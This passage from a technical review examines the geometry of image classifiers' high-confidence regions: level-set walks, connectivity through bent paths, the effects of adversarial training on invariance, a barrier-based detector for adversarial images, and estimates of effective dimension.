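| 0.01 | 400 | 0.96 | 35% | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.985 | 33% | 0.61 |

An ideal classifier's average would thus fall from about 0.82 to 0.35 over the same passes. The network's average falls less, going from 0.09 above the ideal to 0.21 above it. The high triangle figures for unfinished walks are weak evidence of a fault, since most of those blends do contain more goose than anything else.

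The last row shows that confidence depends on more than the position of the endpoints. With η = 0.05, the endpoints come closer to their targets than in the default run, yet the triangle's confidence is higher. That walk covers more than 99% of the distance in its first 100 passes, so the remaining 300 mostly add restoring steps, which probably strengthen the perturbation that maintains the network's answer. Consistent with this, raising ε from 0.0002 to 0.02 increased average line confidence from 0.92 to 0.98 and triangle confidence from 0.53 to 0.60. The measurements therefore depend on the settings of the walk as well as on the network.

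### Are high-confidence regions star-like?

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude from the lines that the regions have a "star-like substructure". A set S is *star-like* if it contains a point s₀, its centre, such that for every point x in S the whole segment from s₀ to x lies in S. In a convex set, every point can serve as the centre. A five-pointed star is star-like around its middle but not convex, because a segment between two neighbouring tips leaves the star. A ring is not star-like, because no point in it can serve as the centre.

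The claim is about high-confidence regions rather than exact contours, because a segment lies in an exact contour only if confidence is constant along it. The evidence is segments from about 1,000 ImageNet photographs to five endpoints each, and from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to nine each. The definition, however, requires a segment to every point of the region. LST finds its endpoints by starting at the supposed centre and moving gradually away, so they may be much easier to reach in a straight line than other points with equal confidence.

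The word "substructure" matters because any collection of segments from one point is star-like, whatever the shape of the region that contains them. The informative facts are how many such segments the region contains, how long they are and where they end. Balasubramanian and colleagues think a region might have as many limbs as there are images in all other classes. Their random choice of targets gives this some support, but they tested only five or nine limbs per source.

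Their comparison with adversarial attacks is evidence against the stronger claim that the whole region is star-like around its photographs. They took 1,000 pairs of photographs, x₁ and x₂, from different classes and perturbed x₁ slightly until the normal ResNet-50 assigned it to x₂'s class. One version of the attack minimized the cross-entropy loss for that class. Another, from earlier work by Sabour and colleagues, made the activations in a hidden layer resemble those for x₂. The researchers then measured confidence in x₂'s class along the straight line between x₂ and the perturbed x₁.

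Median confidence over the pairs was high at both ends of the line but fell to nearly zero in between, while on the corresponding lines from LST it stayed near 1. So for a typical pair, x₂ and the perturbed x₁ both lie in the high-confidence region, but the segment between them leaves it. This means x₂ can't be a centre of the region, even though many straight limbs may start from it. Some other image could still be a centre, but there is no evidence for one.

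Both methods produce a photograph with a small perturbation that makes the network give the wrong class, so the contrast is striking. It probably arises because the attack adjusts its perturbation only for images very close to x₁. Halfway along the line, this perturbation has half its strength and the picture underneath is a blend of the two images. LST builds up its perturbation from corrections at a long series of blends, so the perturbation is more likely to work on blends too. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because only the attack had a limit on the size of its perturbation.

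A low point on the straight line between two images doesn't show that they lie in separate regions, although Balasubramanian and colleagues call standard attacks "disconnected". A bent path may avoid the low point, a possibility that *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) investigates. Gaps in a triangle don't show separation either. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested surfaces made of blends of four images with the same predicted label. For a ResNet-50, only 15.9% of 1,000 such surfaces passed their check that the label stayed the same throughout. After moving the failing points, they obtained an acceptable surface in every case. They tested only the predicted label, which can stay the same while confidence falls a long way.

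### Whether adversarial training increases invariance

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude in their slides that adversarially trained models are "significantly more under-sensitive". Adversarial training raises ResNet-50's triangle confidence from 0.56 to 0.83, even though the robust network starts from a lower source confidence. But for DeiT-S, it lowers both the line and triangle figures.

The paper also reports the share of the triangle where confidence is at most δ below that of the source. At δ = 0.3, this share is 76% for the robust DeiT-S and 73% for the normal one, which seems to favour the claim. But the average source confidence is 0.76 for the robust network and 0.85 for the normal one, so the robust network only has to reach 0.46 on average, while the normal one has to reach 0.55. A fairer comparison uses a different δ for each network, so that the resulting thresholds are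 nearly equal:

| Dataset and network | δ | Average threshold | Share of the triangle above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, normal | 0.3 | 0.69 | 54% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, robust | 0.2 | 0.68 | 85% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, normal | 0.2 | 0.65 | 71% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, robust | 0.1 | 0.66 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, normal | 0.3 | 0.69 | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.1 | 0.65 | over 99% |
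| CIFAR-10, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 0.1 | 0.65 | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues | 0 | 0.63 | 89% |

In this comparison, adversarial training increases the high-confidence share for ResNet-50 and the CIFAR-10 networks but reduces it for DeiT-S. Small differences in the table mean little because the thresholds are averages, and source confidence varies widely from image to image for the robust CIFAR-10 networks.

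A triangle also has higher confidence when its endpoints have not fully reached the target. The robust ResNet-50's final RMSE was 0.029. Judging by the normal network's runs with fewer passes, its triangle confidence at that distance would be about 0.65. The robust network's was 0.83, so distance explains only part of the increase.

On CIFAR-10, the robust networks' endpoints were five to six times as far from their targets as the normal network's. On ImageNet, stopping the normal ResNet-50's walks after 100 passes instead of 300 produced a similar increase in distance and raised triangle confidence from 0.61 to 0.91. The robust networks' gains in triangle confidence on CIFAR-10 could therefore come entirely from their endpoints falling short of the targets. The robust DeiT-S's endpoints are also further from their targets, which should raise triangle confidence, but its triangle confidence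 is lower than the normal DeiT-S's.

That leaves ResNet-50 as the only clear case. Even there, the normal and robust networks come from different sources, so they may differ in more than adversarial training. A much better test would be to train several copies with the same recipe but different perturbation limits, then walk each to the same distance from the target.

### The trade-off on handwritten digits

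Tramèr and colleagues varied the perturbation limit on MNIST's handwritten digits. Their argument uses ε*(x), the size of the smallest change to an image x that makes people give it the label of another class. If training forces a network to keep its answer for every change up to a size larger than ε*(x), the network must keep its answer even for a change that makes people switch labels. If the limit is smaller than ε*(x), a change just beyond the limit may fool the network even though people still see the same digit.

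A single distance limit could prevent both errors if the distance measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because with it one could store a single example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest example. Simple pixel distances fall far short of this. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same Euclidean distance as barely visible random noise.

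To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues needed small changes to images that altered which digit people saw. For each of 100 random test digits, they searched the training set for an image of another class that looked similar after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved the digit towards that image, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second attack limited the number of changed pixels instead and removed changes that weren't needed to create the new digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor.

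Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original one. At a limit of 0.4, the automatic attack succeeded on 37% of the digits and the manual one on 88%. At least 90% of the people agreed on a label for each original digit.

The defence by Zhang and colleagues mathematically guarantees that, for 87% of the test digits, their network keeps the correct original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. But people no longer gave many of these digits their original label, so the network's labels matched theirs in only 63% of cases according to the detailed results, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. On the hand-made examples, the match with people's labels fell to 12%. The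 proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where the change to the image has made that label wrong.

Other defences showed the same weakness. On the successful automatic examples at a limit of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five defended networks did so between 8% and 27% of the time. These percentages come from only 37 digits. More convincingly, when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with limits from 0 to 0.4, a higher limit led to lower agreement with people. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 agreed with people less than an undefended one did on changes of 0.3 or more, although its resistance to ordinary attacks hardly extended beyond the training limit.

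Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial two-class problem to explain how a network can ignore such changes and still score well on ordinary test images. The first coordinate is ½ or −½ and alone determines the true class. The second is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but in the cleaned-up dataset it nearly always matches the class. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate scores well on the dataset and withstands any change of up to 0.99 per coordinate. However, changing the first coordinate by slightly more than ½ reverses the true class without changing the classifier's output. MNIST has similar features, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in the dataset but doesn't determine whether a digit is an 8.

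This mechanism doesn't directly explain the robust ResNet-50 result, because changes within the network's training limit of 4/255 are far too small to turn a goose into a terrier. Tramèr and colleagues expected the trade-off to appear on complex natural images only once networks became robust to much larger changes. Their finding that invariance extends beyond the training limit is the closest parallel to the ResNet-50 result, but it comes from much simpler images.

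### Larger regions and more recognizable contents

Some research points in the opposite direction. Tramèr and colleagues themselves mention work by Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to make two visibly different images produce similar internal activations in a robust network, but much easier in a normal one. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes a related study by Feather and colleagues, who constructed images that matched a reference picture's activations at a chosen layer and asked people to classify them. Images matched at deep layers resembled noise. Of the training methods they compared, adversarial training improved people's accuracy most but did not close the gap between people and the network.

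*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also compared images that a unit in a network's output layer responds to in the same way. People classified these images better when they came from a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length than from a normal one. Training that instead limited the change to each colour value, as for the robust networks in the LST experiments, produced even more interpretable images overall. But people and other networks could not fully make sense of the robust ResNet-50's invariances.

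These results are compatible with the larger triangles. Triangle confidence measures how much of a chosen flat surface the network assigns to one class, while the human studies measure whether images the network treats alike also look alike to people. A robust network might ignore fewer changes that people find important and still be confident over more of the space between photographs. The traces of the source in the robust DeiT-S endpoints also fit this view. The claim that adversarial training increases invariance is therefore too general unless it specifies the layer, the kind of change and its size.

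### Possible remedies

Balasubramanian and colleagues expect the problem to be hard to fix because LST finds that high-confidence regions extend towards images of every class tested. One could train the network to distinguish a single pair of classes, such as geese and terriers, more carefully by using many altered images of both. But the researchers think that doing this for each pair would probably be ineffective and require too much computation.

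This is a hypothesis that they didn't test. It assumes that training against one extension does little to shorten the others. Ordinary adversarial training also covers only a small fraction of the possible perturbations, yet the resistance it produces carries over to new images to some degree. Whether resistance from training on walks would carry over in the same way is an open question.

Training a network on these endpoints would take a lot of computation. At about one second per 400-pass walk, producing one endpoint for each of a million training images would take about 12 days on the graphics card used for the timings. Recomputing the endpoints on each of 90 passes through the data would take almost three years for the walks alone. The same card could run a 10-step PGD attack on a million images in about seven hours. Using many cards in parallel would make the experiment feasible, and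 fine-tuning an existing network would take less computation than training a new one. But old endpoints become less useful as the weights change, and it isn't clear what label to give the blends along the way.

One method in the LST results, by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, aims to limit excessive robustness by reducing unnecessarily large margins between images and the decision boundary. Their network's triangle confidence is 0.87, almost the same as the 0.89 of TRADES, so by that measure the method did not noticeably shrink the high-confidence region.

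In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested a more direct remedy on MNIST. They used the program by Tramèr and colleagues to produce 500 altered digits and asked ten people to label them. They trained a small convolutional network on these digits, on ordinary adversarial examples, or on both. They then measured accuracy on 100 ordinary adversarial examples and on the hand-made invariance examples from the earlier study.

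| Training | Unaltered digits | Adversarial examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding the invariance examples afterwards removed much of the protection against ordinary attacks. Adversarial training had lowered the score on invariance examples by 22 percentage points. Training on both kinds at once recovered 13 of those points, which still left the score below the normal network's, and lowered the score on adversarial examples by 10 points. Training was also unstable. After 923 iterations the two scores were 87% and 76%, but the researchers chose this iteration using the test results, so the scores probably overstate what is achievable in practice.

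When Rauter and colleagues retrained the normal network using the program's labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%, because many of the altered digits didn't look to people like the class the program had assigned them. LST endpoints partly avoid this problem because those from normal networks are nearly copies of correctly labelled photographs. But the altered digits don't depend on any particular network, so researchers can produce and label them once and reuse them throughout training.

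Data augmentation takes less work. Tramèr and colleagues randomly rotated and shifted the training digits before adding adversarial perturbations, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often on invariance examples. With large perturbation limits, however, these networks still did worse than an undefended one.

Two 2025 papers on measuring uncertainty discuss a constraint on a network's internal features that might help. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "feature collapse", in which different inputs produce identical features. A bi-Lipschitz constraint rules this out by requiring, for some positive constants a and b,

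a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖,

where h(x) is the list of features for input x. The upper bound prevents small changes from having large effects, and the lower bound prevents large changes from having almost none. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) adds a term to the training loss that encourages both bounds.

The lower bound can't guarantee that the classifier's answer changes, because the last layer may still ignore the features that differ, as it did in the invertible networks of 2018. But the preserved features could help a separate detector. If a terrier-like image is labeled "goose", its features may be unusually far from those of the training geese, and the detector could flag it. We know of no test of this idea, or of any other remedy from 2025 or 2026, on LST endpoints.

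*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) relates large input changes that leave a network's answer the same to research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The paper calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to such changes. For MNIST, experiments by Tramèr and colleagues suggest it does not, at least when training uses a single pixel-based limit. For natural photographs, conflicting results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S leave the question open.

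## Whether high-confidence regions are connected, and how large they are

A region is *connected* if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path, straight or bent, that stays inside it. Jakub Vrabel, Ori Shem-Ur, Yaron Oz and David Krueger searched for bent paths in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (ICLR 2025). They took the idea from research on network weights, which had found that simple paths of low loss often connect separately trained networks. Vrabel and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied the image instead.

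A *mode* of a class is an image whose loss for that class is below a small threshold, so the modes of a class make up a high-confidence region. A *loss barrier* is a rise in the loss between two modes. In most of the experiments, a path counts as successful if its loss never exceeds 0.001, a confidence of at least 0.999.

### Going around a barrier

The procedure starts from two modes of the same class, A and C.

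1. Blend A into C in equal steps and compute the loss of each blend.
2. Find the blend with the highest loss, B.
3. Lower the loss of B by gradient descent on its pixels, moving only at right angles to the line from A to C. Call the result B′.
4. Draw straight lines from A to B′ and from B′ to C, and compute the loss along both.
5. If a line still has a barrier above the threshold, repeat the procedure on that line.

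Without the restriction in step 3, gradient descent could lower the loss by sliding B back towards A, which would leave the barrier in place. If g is the gradient of the loss and u is the unit vector from A to C, the search moves along −(g − (g · u)u). Unlike LST's projection, this one removes the part of the gradient along the line and keeps the rest, because the aim is to raise confidence.

Vrabel and colleagues first tried this on GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet, using validation images with losses of about 0.0001 or less. For two photographs of jackfruit, they computed 1,000 blends and ran 1,024 iterations of descent from the worst one. Two penalties kept B′ close to B and discouraged sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. One bend was enough to bring the whole path below the threshold. The largest change to any pixel was between 1% and 5% of the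 brightest pixel's value, so B and B′ look almost the same.

Every image on the new path is an ordinary blend plus a multiple of the same faint pattern, B′ − B. The pattern gets stronger from A to B′ and weaker from B′ to C. It works like an adversarial perturbation, except that it raises the classifier's confidence in "jackfruit" on a picture of two overlapping jackfruit.

This makes the connection less surprising. If nearly every image has a close neighbour that the network classifies with high confidence as a jackfruit, the jackfruit region passes close to nearly every blend, and the search only has to link these neighbours. A connected region is therefore not evidence that the network has learned what jackfruit have in common. It isn't a fault either. A perfect classifier would probably have connected regions too, because one can usually turn one goose into another gradually, through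 pictures that all show a goose.

The procedure also connected two less natural images, which Vrabel and colleagues generated from random noise and GoogLeNet classified as golf balls with almost zero loss. One partly resembled a golf ball and the other was a fine-grained pattern with no visible object, but the path between them needed only one bend.

They obtained similar results for a vision transformer on ImageNet and for three networks on CIFAR-10. In the two simplest CIFAR-10 networks, some pairs had no barrier, which the researchers suspect is due to near-duplicates shared by the training and test images. But for newer vision transformers, trained with heavy data augmentation and regularization, the lowest loss on validation images was about 0.05, a confidence of 0.95, so none of the images counted as modes. In a few tests the researchers could still connect such images, but they usually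 needed three or more segments.

### An earlier search that checked only the label

These examples come from a small number of pairs. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had run a larger search in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), but they required only that the predicted label stay the same along the path, not that confidence stay high.

Their algorithm takes the midpoint between two images with the same predicted label. If the midpoint has a different label, the algorithm adds the smallest perturbation that restores the shared label. It then checks both halves of the path and repeats the process on them until the whole path keeps the label. The researchers checked points spaced at about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images.

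The experiments on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, used 1,000 pairs of images in each of three cases. The first image was always a validation photograph. The second was another photograph with the same predicted label, an adversarially perturbed photograph of something else, or adversarially perturbed random noise. The algorithm found a path for every pair, with about ten intermediate anchor points on average. GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 gave similar results.

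The paths were almost straight, with an average length only 1 + 10⁻⁴ times the straight-line distance between their ends. A path of that length can't stray from the line by more than ½√((1 + 10⁻⁴)² − 1), or 0.7%, of that distance. For two photographs with an RMSE of 0.385 between them, as estimated earlier for the LST experiments, this limit is 0.0027, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels.

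Even so, the regions are not convex. When Fawzi and colleagues blended two random images with the same label, the blend kept that label about 80% of the time. Blends of more images kept it much less often. A region can therefore contain a nearly straight path between two photographs but exclude many of the points around that path.

Neither group proved that its paths stay inside the region at the points it did not sample. Vrabel and colleagues sampled 500 points along each bent path, so neighbouring samples on a path between two typical photographs would differ by about a fifth of a brightness level. The loss could in principle rise and fall within that distance. A proven limit on how fast the loss can change would rule this out, but neither group computed one.

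### Why attacks meet higher barriers

Vrabel and colleagues then compared the loss along straight lines between two real photographs with the loss along lines from a real photograph to an adversarial image. They drew seven pairs of photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and dropped the two pairs per class whose images differed most in loss, leaving 5,000. For the adversarial pairs, they replaced one photograph with an image from another class, altered until GoogLeNet assigned it to the remaining photograph's class, and filtered the pairs in the same way. They computed the loss at 250 steps along each line.

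| Loss on the straight line | Real–real pairs | Real–adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Highest loss, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Rise above the worse endpoint, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Rise above the worse endpoint, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |

The median lowest confidence along the line is 0.17 for real–real pairs and 0.0025 for real–adversarial pairs. But much of the low confidence between real photographs is already present at an endpoint. The worse photograph of a real–real pair has an average loss of 1.27, calculated by subtracting the mean rise from the mean highest loss. Many of these photographs are therefore far from being modes by the researchers' own definition, unlike those in the jackfruit example. The rise above the worse endpoint is a fairer comparison, and it makes the contrast stronger. The median line between two real photographs loses about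 37% of the worse photograph's confidence, whereas the median line to an adversarial image loses 99.5% of the worse endpoint's confidence.

This agrees with the drop in confidence that Balasubramanian and colleagues found on straight lines to attacked images. They called those images "disconnected", but a bent path can stay at high confidence where a straight line does not. Vrabel and colleagues altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet classified it as a golf ball, then looked for a path to it from a real golf ball. With one bend, both segments of the path still had secondary barriers well above the threshold. Bending each segment in the same way removed these barriers, so the altered revolver is in the same high-confidence region as the real golf ball.

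The published evidence for confidence this close to 1 consists of worked examples, with no success rate over many pairs. The statistics from the 5,000 pairs cover only straight lines. Fawzi and colleagues connected 1,000 adversarial pairs, which makes it more likely that the result is general, although their paths only had to keep the same label.

The researchers suggest that adversarial images have weaker connections because they started out in another class and so lie near the edge of the region, but they did not measure the distance to the edge. Another possible explanation, suggested earlier for the LST comparison, is that an attack's perturbation works only near its starting point. This would produce a barrier even if the attacked image were deep inside the region.

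*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), which measures how strongly the boundaries between classes curve, concludes that adversarial examples occupy dense regions of input space. This also counts against Szegedy and colleagues' original description of them as rare pockets that random sampling would hardly ever find. A dense set of errors can still fall into many separate pieces, so this conclusion complements the path searches but can't replace them.

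A connected region may also have a disconnected contour. For example, the space between two concentric spheres is connected, but its surface consists of two separate spheres. A walk can get from one sphere to the other only by leaving the surface and crossing the space between them. The bent paths show only that the region is connected, which is enough for LST.

### Using barriers to detect attacks

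If adversarial images lie behind high barriers, those barriers could help detect them. Vrabel and colleagues built a detector this way. They chose one low-loss reference image for each class. To test an image, they computed the loss along the line from it to the reference image for its predicted class, then appended the network's sorted logits to this curve. A simple classifier judged whether the image was adversarial by comparing its curve with those of known examples.

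They tested the detector on an existing benchmark with a VGG-16 network. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Random guessing gives 50%. Among the attacks tested, FGSM takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. BIM repeats such steps, and PGD does the same from a random start. DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Carlini and Wagner's attack minimizes the size of the perturbation.

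| Attack | CIFAR-10, barriers | CIFAR-10, best other detector | CIFAR-100, barriers | CIFAR-100, best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 100% | 72.8% | 100% |
| BIM | 98.6% | 100% | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| PGD | 97.4% | 99.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| DeepFool | 96.9% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.3% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 94.7% |

The barrier detector compares best with the other methods on the two attacks that are hardest for them to detect. The researchers write that it outperforms those methods on both attacks, which is true except for DeepFool on CIFAR-100. They also put it at a disadvantage by using one classifier for all attacks, while the other methods had a separate one for each. It needs only the network's outputs, whereas the strongest competing methods use the network's internal features.

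Vrabel and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each attack changes the loss. FGSM, BIM and PGD, as used here, only raise the loss for the correct class. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool also lower the loss for one particular wrong class, which should make the barrier more distinct. This explanation fits the poor result for FGSM, but on CIFAR-10 the detector recognizes BIM slightly better than Carlini and Wagner's attack, and PGD slightly better than DeepFool. It falls behind the other detectors on BIM and PGD mainly because they recognize those attacks almost perfectly.

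None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. The researchers acknowledge that an *adaptive attack*, one designed against the defence, could defeat it. They left testing such an attack for later because their detector isn't differentiable, so an attacker can't defeat it just by following its gradient.

An attacker may not need that gradient. The detector checks for a barrier between the image and a known reference image, and LST produces images that are connected to their source by a straight line of high confidence. Someone who knew the reference image for "goose" could start a walk there and end it near a terrier photograph. On the normal ResNet-50, the average confidence on such lines was 0.96, which leaves little barrier to detect. Keeping the reference images secret or using several per class would make this harder. The published benchmark doesn't show how the detector would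 perform against such walks.

### The percolation argument

Vrabel and colleagues also propose a general reason for connected regions, based on *percolation theory*, the mathematics of how fluid seeps through porous material. If each cell in a large grid is filled independently with probability p, the filled cells form small, separate clusters when p is small. Above a critical value of p, one cluster extends across the whole grid. This critical value is about 0.59 on a flat square grid. In many dimensions, each cell has many more neighbours, so the critical value falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.

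To apply this to a network, suppose its output is a single number f(x) between 0 and 1. Choose a small tolerance δ and cover the range of outputs with overlapping intervals: 0 to δ, δ/2 to 3δ/2, δ to 2δ and so on. The proof sketch shows that an untrained network is almost always Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant M,

|f(x + Δx) − f(x)| ≤ M‖Δx‖.

One can therefore divide input space into cubes small enough that all outputs inside a cube fall into one interval, and label each cube with its interval. Along a route through neighbouring cubes with the same label, the output changes by at most δ. Checking whether a path joins two inputs then reduces to checking whether a chain of neighbouring cubes with the same label joins their cubes.

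Now assume that each cube receives a given label with probability p, independently of all others. Let P be the probability that a cube with this label belongs to the large cluster. It stays outside only if none of its neighbours both shares its label and belongs to the cluster. The sketch counts d neighbours, ignores closed loops and arrives at

1 − P = (1 − pP)^d ≈ e^(−dpP).

If dp is below 1, the only solution of the approximate equation is P = 0, so there is no large cluster. P is 0.80 at dp = 2 and 0.993 at dp = 5. For larger values of dp, the share of cubes outside the cluster is about e^(−dp). With p = 0.01, dp is 0.03 in three dimensions, so there is no large cluster. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, dp is 30.7, and only about 5 cubes in 100 trillion are outside the cluster.

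From this the researchers conjecture that as the number of dimensions grows, almost any two inputs with similar outputs are connected, and the probability of an exception shrinks exponentially. They don't call it a theorem because the labels of nearby cubes are not independent. Two neighbouring cubes share a face, on which their outputs are equal, so their labels must be identical or overlapping intervals.

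The researchers expect correlation to help connect high-confidence regions, since the outputs of nearby inputs tend to be positively correlated, and a cube should be more likely to have a matching neighbour if its neighbours resemble it. But positive correlation doesn't guarantee connection. For example, the function f(x) = (1 + cos x₁)/2 depends on only one of d coordinates. Neighbouring points have almost the same output, yet the points where f is at least 0.9 form parallel slabs with gaps between them. Adding more coordinates makes the slabs larger but never joins them. A randomly initialized network is unlikely to compute this function, but a proof of connection would have to rule out anything similar.

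The argument also covers only untrained networks, because training makes the weights depend on the data. It predicts that a path exists, but not that the path is simple. A chain of cubes could wind through the whole input space, while the paths found in trained networks are almost straight. Vrabel and colleagues speculate that the paths are so straight because of implicit regularization, the tendency of training to favour simple functions.

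They tested an untrained ResNet-18 with random weights and inputs of CIFAR-10 size. No photograph has a reliably low loss on such a network, so they started from random noise and optimized two different inputs until both had losses below 0.0005 for the same class. After two rounds of the path procedure, the loss stayed below 0.001 along a four-segment path between them. Connected regions therefore don't depend entirely on what a network learns from data.

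This is limited evidence for the conjecture, however, because the experiment joined specially optimized inputs at one fixed dimension, while the conjecture concerns randomly chosen inputs as the number of dimensions grows. The researchers also couldn't repeat the experiment on GoogLeNet, where the optimization failed to produce low-loss inputs, probably because of the larger input size.

They also tracked the straight-line barriers between such synthetic inputs during training, using five pairs for each class. The barriers fell during the first batches, then levelled off, and later varied more widely. So training seems to make the connections straighter only at first.

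### Measuring size with random subspaces

A connected region can still be as thin as a thread, so its size has to be measured separately. Volume is a poor measure in high dimensions because it is so sensitive to small changes in radius. In 3,072 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) instead measures a region's size by how easily a random slice through input space hits it.

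In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always meets a random plane but almost always misses another random line. More generally, two random flat subspaces of a D-dimensional space almost always meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. So if random d-dimensional slices reliably hit a region but lower-dimensional ones miss it, the region behaves like a flat subspace of D − d dimensions.

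For each slice, Fort and colleagues picked a training image from a class other than the target class and d random perpendicular directions. Every image in the slice is the starting image plus some combination of these directions, so d numbers describe it. They adjusted those numbers by gradient descent to make the network as confident as possible in the target class. They repeated this ten times for each value of d and fitted a smooth curve to the highest confidence reached. The value of d at which the curve crosses 50% gives the estimate.

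On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 with over 90% accuracy crossed this mark at fewer than 72 of 3,072 dimensions for all ten classes, so each class's region has an effective dimension above 3,000. If the search misses a region that a slice contains, the estimate comes out too low, which means such misses can't explain the high numbers.

The images themselves vary in far fewer directions. For one CIFAR-10 class, Fort and colleagues needed an average of 98 principal components (the directions in which the images vary most) to account for 90% of the variance. Two other measures of dimension gave 260 and 4.5. So the training images hardly vary in most of the directions in which a network stays confident.

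### How a solid region can have a smaller effective dimension

A high-confidence region normally has all D dimensions in the ordinary sense, but its effective dimension measures how wide it appears from the starting image.

Suppose the region is a solid ball of radius r, and its centre is at distance R from the starting image. A random slice of d dimensions typically passes the centre at a distance of R√(1 − d/D). It hits the ball if this is at most r, or

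d ≥ D(1 − r²/R²).

The effective dimension of the ball is therefore about D r²/R². If r is a tenth of R, this is only 31 on CIFAR-10, and a slice would need about 3,041 dimensions to hit the ball reliably. The ball still has all 3,072 dimensions, but its effective dimension is low because its radius is small relative to its distance from the starting image. To reach an effective dimension of 3,000, its radius would have to be 98.8% of R, so the starting image would lie almost on its surface.

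For other shapes, Fort and colleagues use the *Gaussian width*. Draw a vector g whose D entries are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and find the point x of a set T that lies furthest in that direction. The average over many such vectors,

w(T) = E[ max over x in T of g · x ],

is the set's Gaussian width. Before applying it, one projects the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting image, because a slice through that image hits the region exactly when it hits the projection. The effective dimension is the squared width of the projection. For a flat subspace of n dimensions through the starting image, the width is about √n, so the effective dimension is n, as it should be. For the ball, the width is about √D r/R, which gives the same result as the direct calculation.

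Gordon's "escape through a mesh" theorem connects the width to the slices. With k = D − d, it implies for large k that

probability of a miss ≥ 1 − (7/2) exp(−(√k − w)²/18), if w is less than √k.

Slices therefore almost always miss the region when the width is well below √k. Fort and colleagues set the threshold where the two are equal, which gives w² = D − d. If half of all 72-dimensional slices hit a region, the inequality alone guarantees an effective dimension of only about 2,400. The figure of 3,000 also assumes that the region behaves like a flat subspace near the threshold. Either figure implies that the regions are very large.

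### Large regions or nearby ones

The projection onto a sphere discards distance, so a small region close to the starting image can have the same effective dimension as a large region far away. Adversarial examples are close to almost every photograph, at an average distance of 0.21 for the normal CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 attack paper. By the formula for random subspaces, an attacker limited to 72 random dimensions would need a perturbation √(3,072/72) = 6.5 times as long, or about 1.4. Spread over all colour values, that is an RMSE of 0.025, or about six brightness levels. A perturbation towards one chosen class would be somewhat longer. Slices with few dimensions could therefore reach a class simply because its region passes close to every starting image.

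Fort and colleagues report that models with a higher effective dimension are more robust to random noise and to common image corruptions, such as those in CIFAR-10-C. This seems to contradict the idea that a high effective dimension comes mainly from wrong classes being close, since that closeness should make models less robust. However, the comparison included WideResNets of eleven widths, and the wider networks had both higher accuracy and higher effective dimension, so width may account for part of the correlation. The tests also didn't cover adversarially trained networks, for which LST gave conflicting results.

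Training data had a clearer effect. Fort and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each until it classified all its training images correctly. The effective dimension rose with the number of images, and data augmentation raised it further. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels had regions of lower dimension than networks trained on correct labels. The researchers suggest that additional images may join regions that were previously separate. Their method can't confirm this, because each search finds one point and doesn't show whether two such points lie in the same connected region.

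Averaging the confidences of several separately trained networks improved accuracy but lowered the effective dimension of the high-confidence regions. For small groups of networks, the number of slice dimensions needed to reach a class grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. One would expect this if the networks' regions were oriented at random relative to one another, since an image has to lie in several regions at once to keep the average confidence high. Of the ways to improve accuracy that the researchers tested, only this one made the regions smaller.

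## Walks that keep the whole output fixed

LST limits changes in confidence for only one class, so the network's other outputs can change during the walk. A stricter walk keeps every output constant.

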